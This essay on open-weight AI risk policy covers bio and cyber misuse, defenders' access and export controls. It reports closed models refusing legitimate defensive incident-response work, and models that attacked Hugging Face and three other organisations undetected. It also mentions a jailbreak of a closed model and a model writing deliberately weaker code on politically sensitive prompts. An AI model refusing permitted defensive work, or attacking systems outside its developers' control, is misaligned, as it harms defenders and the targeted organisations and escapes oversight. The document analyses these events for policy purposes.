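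Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, dispute the common reassurance that making a weapon requires tacit knowledge, the practical skill gained only by doing the work. They cite a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to make a bomb. His case shows that a determined individual can learn more than experts might expect, though making explosives provides only limited evidence about growing a virus.

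Most of this evidence concerns AI in general, not the extra risk from publishing weights. OpenAI addressed that risk more directly when it fine-tuned gpt-oss as an attacker might and tested the result. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* reports that this version performed worse than o3, a closed model OpenAI already sold. That is good evidence that releasing gpt-oss added little to what closed models could do, but it doesn't show whether stronger open models released since have added more.

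If open models trailed in biology by the same four to seven months as in hacking, an open model with GPT-5.5's knowledge of biology would have been due between August and November 2026. UK AISI warns against drawing such conclusions from its hacking tests, so the date is only a rough guess. Still, it suggests that officials can't rely for long on reassuring results from 2024 and 2025.

### What researchers and defenders gain

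Open weights also make some safety work possible. Researchers who want to study how a model works internally need its weights, and UK AISI uses open models for some of its own research. Kapoor and colleagues add that companies often retire closed models, after which nobody can repeat experiments that relied on them. A model that refuses offensive requests also can't be used for some research, such as a study that simulated how people behave online, including the abuse. But published weights don't reveal the training data, so researchers may be unable to tell whether a model did well on a test because the answers were in that data.

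The July attack on Hugging Face is a more practical example. The company investigated it with GLM-5.2 after closed models' safeguards blocked its requests. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the intruders' agents left a log of more than 17,000 events, and AI analysed it in hours instead of the usual days. Fortune (2026) reports that the closed models that refused much of the work were Anthropic's Opus and Fable.

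Hugging Face also avoided sending the stolen credentials in the log to another company, because it ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines. The episode shows that a defender may need a model that nobody else can block, but GLM-5.2 was good enough here even though it was several months behind the frontier.

People drew different conclusions from the incident. Sacks said that "the guardrails actually impaired defensive security" and that American models shouldn't refuse tasks that Chinese ones accept (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*). Hugging Face was more cautious, although its business depends on open models. It said the incident was not an argument against safeguards on hosted models, and advised other companies to have their own model ready before an attack.

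### Failures of closed models

The attackers in that case were OpenAI's own closed models, so keeping weights private didn't prevent the attack, which OpenAI (2026) describes as an incident during a model evaluation. Anthropic later reported that its models had attacked three organisations. According to Just Security's *Regulate, Don’t Ban, Chinese AI Models*, neither company noticed the attacks while they were happening.

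These incidents are good evidence that closed developers can lose control of their models, but they are a poor guide to how much misuse open release adds, because no outsider had asked the models to attack anyone. The reported jailbreak of Fable in June, which led the Commerce Department to restrict the model, is more relevant. A jailbreak is a way of getting a model to answer requests it should refuse. If jailbreaks are common, criminals can already get help from closed models, so an equally capable open model adds less risk.

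But the developer of a closed model can repair its safeguards after they fail. Anthropic withdrew Fable and brought it back with extra safeguards, which Moonshot can't do with copies of K3 that people have already downloaded. A closed model that fails occasionally and gets repaired may still be safer than an open model without working safeguards. How much safer depends on how quickly the developer notices misuse, and the July attacks give little reason to expect quick detection.

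### Whether wide access helps defenders

In software security, attackers and defenders can use the same model. A defender has to find every flaw, because an attacker needs only one. But defenders can examine their own code and monitor their own systems, which outsiders usually can't. Kapoor and colleagues therefore thought AI could favour defenders who had access to tools at least as good as the attackers' and invested in using them.

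Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, told Forlini that open source was the fastest way to get these tools to everyone, "not just the biggest companies". UK AISI argues that keeping the strongest models closed at first lets defenders with access find and repair flaws before anyone can use a similar model without safeguards.

The value of that delay depends on how quickly people install patches. Suppose a closed model finds a serious flaw, the software maker releases a patch immediately, and 15 per cent of the organisations still vulnerable install it each month. About 52 per cent would still be exposed after 4 months, 32 per cent after 7 months and 20 per cent after 10 months. The shorter the lag before an open model can find the same flaw, the more targets remain.

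This supports a temporary advantage for closed models only if the defenders who need those models can get them. After June, Anthropic limited Mythos 5 to approved American institutions. A small hospital, or a company in another country, may have to wait for an open model, which can leave it less protected in the meantime.

In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, Uren (2026) argues that it is already too late to keep powerful hacking tools away from criminals. He agrees with the cyber-security agencies of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which were urging organisations to prepare. K3's results a month later partly support him, because the model could attack a small, weakly defended network, but it was still far behind Mythos-class models.

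Biology probably favours attackers more because, as Amodei argued, defences take much longer to develop. Wide access is more dangerous in biology if a model can remove an important obstacle to making a weapon. If the main obstacles are materials and laboratory work, restricting weights would achieve less than, for example, checking who orders dangerous genetic material. Brent and McKelvey's argument about tacit knowledge bears directly on which of these is true.

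Developers could also offer biological tools through a website and keep the weights private. The biosecurity organisation NTI (2026) notes that this may prevent some misuse but can make it harder for outsiders to see what the tools can do, and governments need that information to write sensible rules.

### When the weights come from abroad

Even if open weights add a serious risk, no government can recall a file that a foreign company has already published. Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* accepts this but still favours limits on American companies that host Chinese models, partly because of risks to users. For example, the security firm CrowdStrike found that DeepSeek-R1 became up to 50% more likely to write code with serious security flaws when a request mentioned subjects sensitive to the Chinese Communist Party.

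That is a reason to keep such a model out of a defence contractor's software. But a ban on ordinary business use wouldn't stop criminals, as Lambert and Amodei both argued.

Limits on hosting could still hinder criminals who lack their own hardware. At one byte each, K3's 2.8 trillion parameters occupy 2.8 terabytes, so holding them in memory would take ten AI chips with 288 gigabytes each. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) accordingly describes the risk from the largest open models as concentrated among well-resourced attackers. Most other people would have to rent the chips. Kapoor and colleagues note that companies that host a model know which model their customers are using, so they could watch for misuse without denying the model to everyone else. But an attacker could choose a foreign host, and smaller models with similar abilities may follow.

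The article in favour of regulating Chinese models proposes requiring any model, American or Chinese, to pass tests for cyber, biological and loss-of-control risks before entering the American market. Equal treatment would make the rule harder to use as cover for protectionism, and Moonshot would have a reason to improve its safeguards if it wanted American customers. But the rule wouldn't stop criminals, and neither would a ban.

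A limit on American open-weight developers would reduce misuse only if their models were more dangerous than those already available from abroad. Blocking the release of a model weaker than K3 would prevent very little misuse, while blocking one as good at hacking as Mythos could prevent much more, at least until a foreign developer published an equivalent. A rule aimed at marginal risk would therefore have to account for the best open model already available, which a fixed compute threshold doesn't do.

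Governments have more influence before a model exists. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that export controls can still work, but only at the right chokepoints. Chips are the most obvious one, and delaying open-weight models further would give defenders more time. That benefit depends on enforcement, and American officials say Moonshot obtained restricted chips both directly and through data centres in Thailand.

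China's government can stop a Chinese company from publishing a model's weights, and it may have its own reasons to do so. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) reported in July that Beijing was apparently considering export restrictions that would cover open-weight models. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls managing the risks of these models an "area of mutual interest" between countries, because the weights cross borders easily. An agreement between China and the United States to test the most capable models before release would reduce the risk more than an American ban on using them, though each government would need a way to check that the other was complying.
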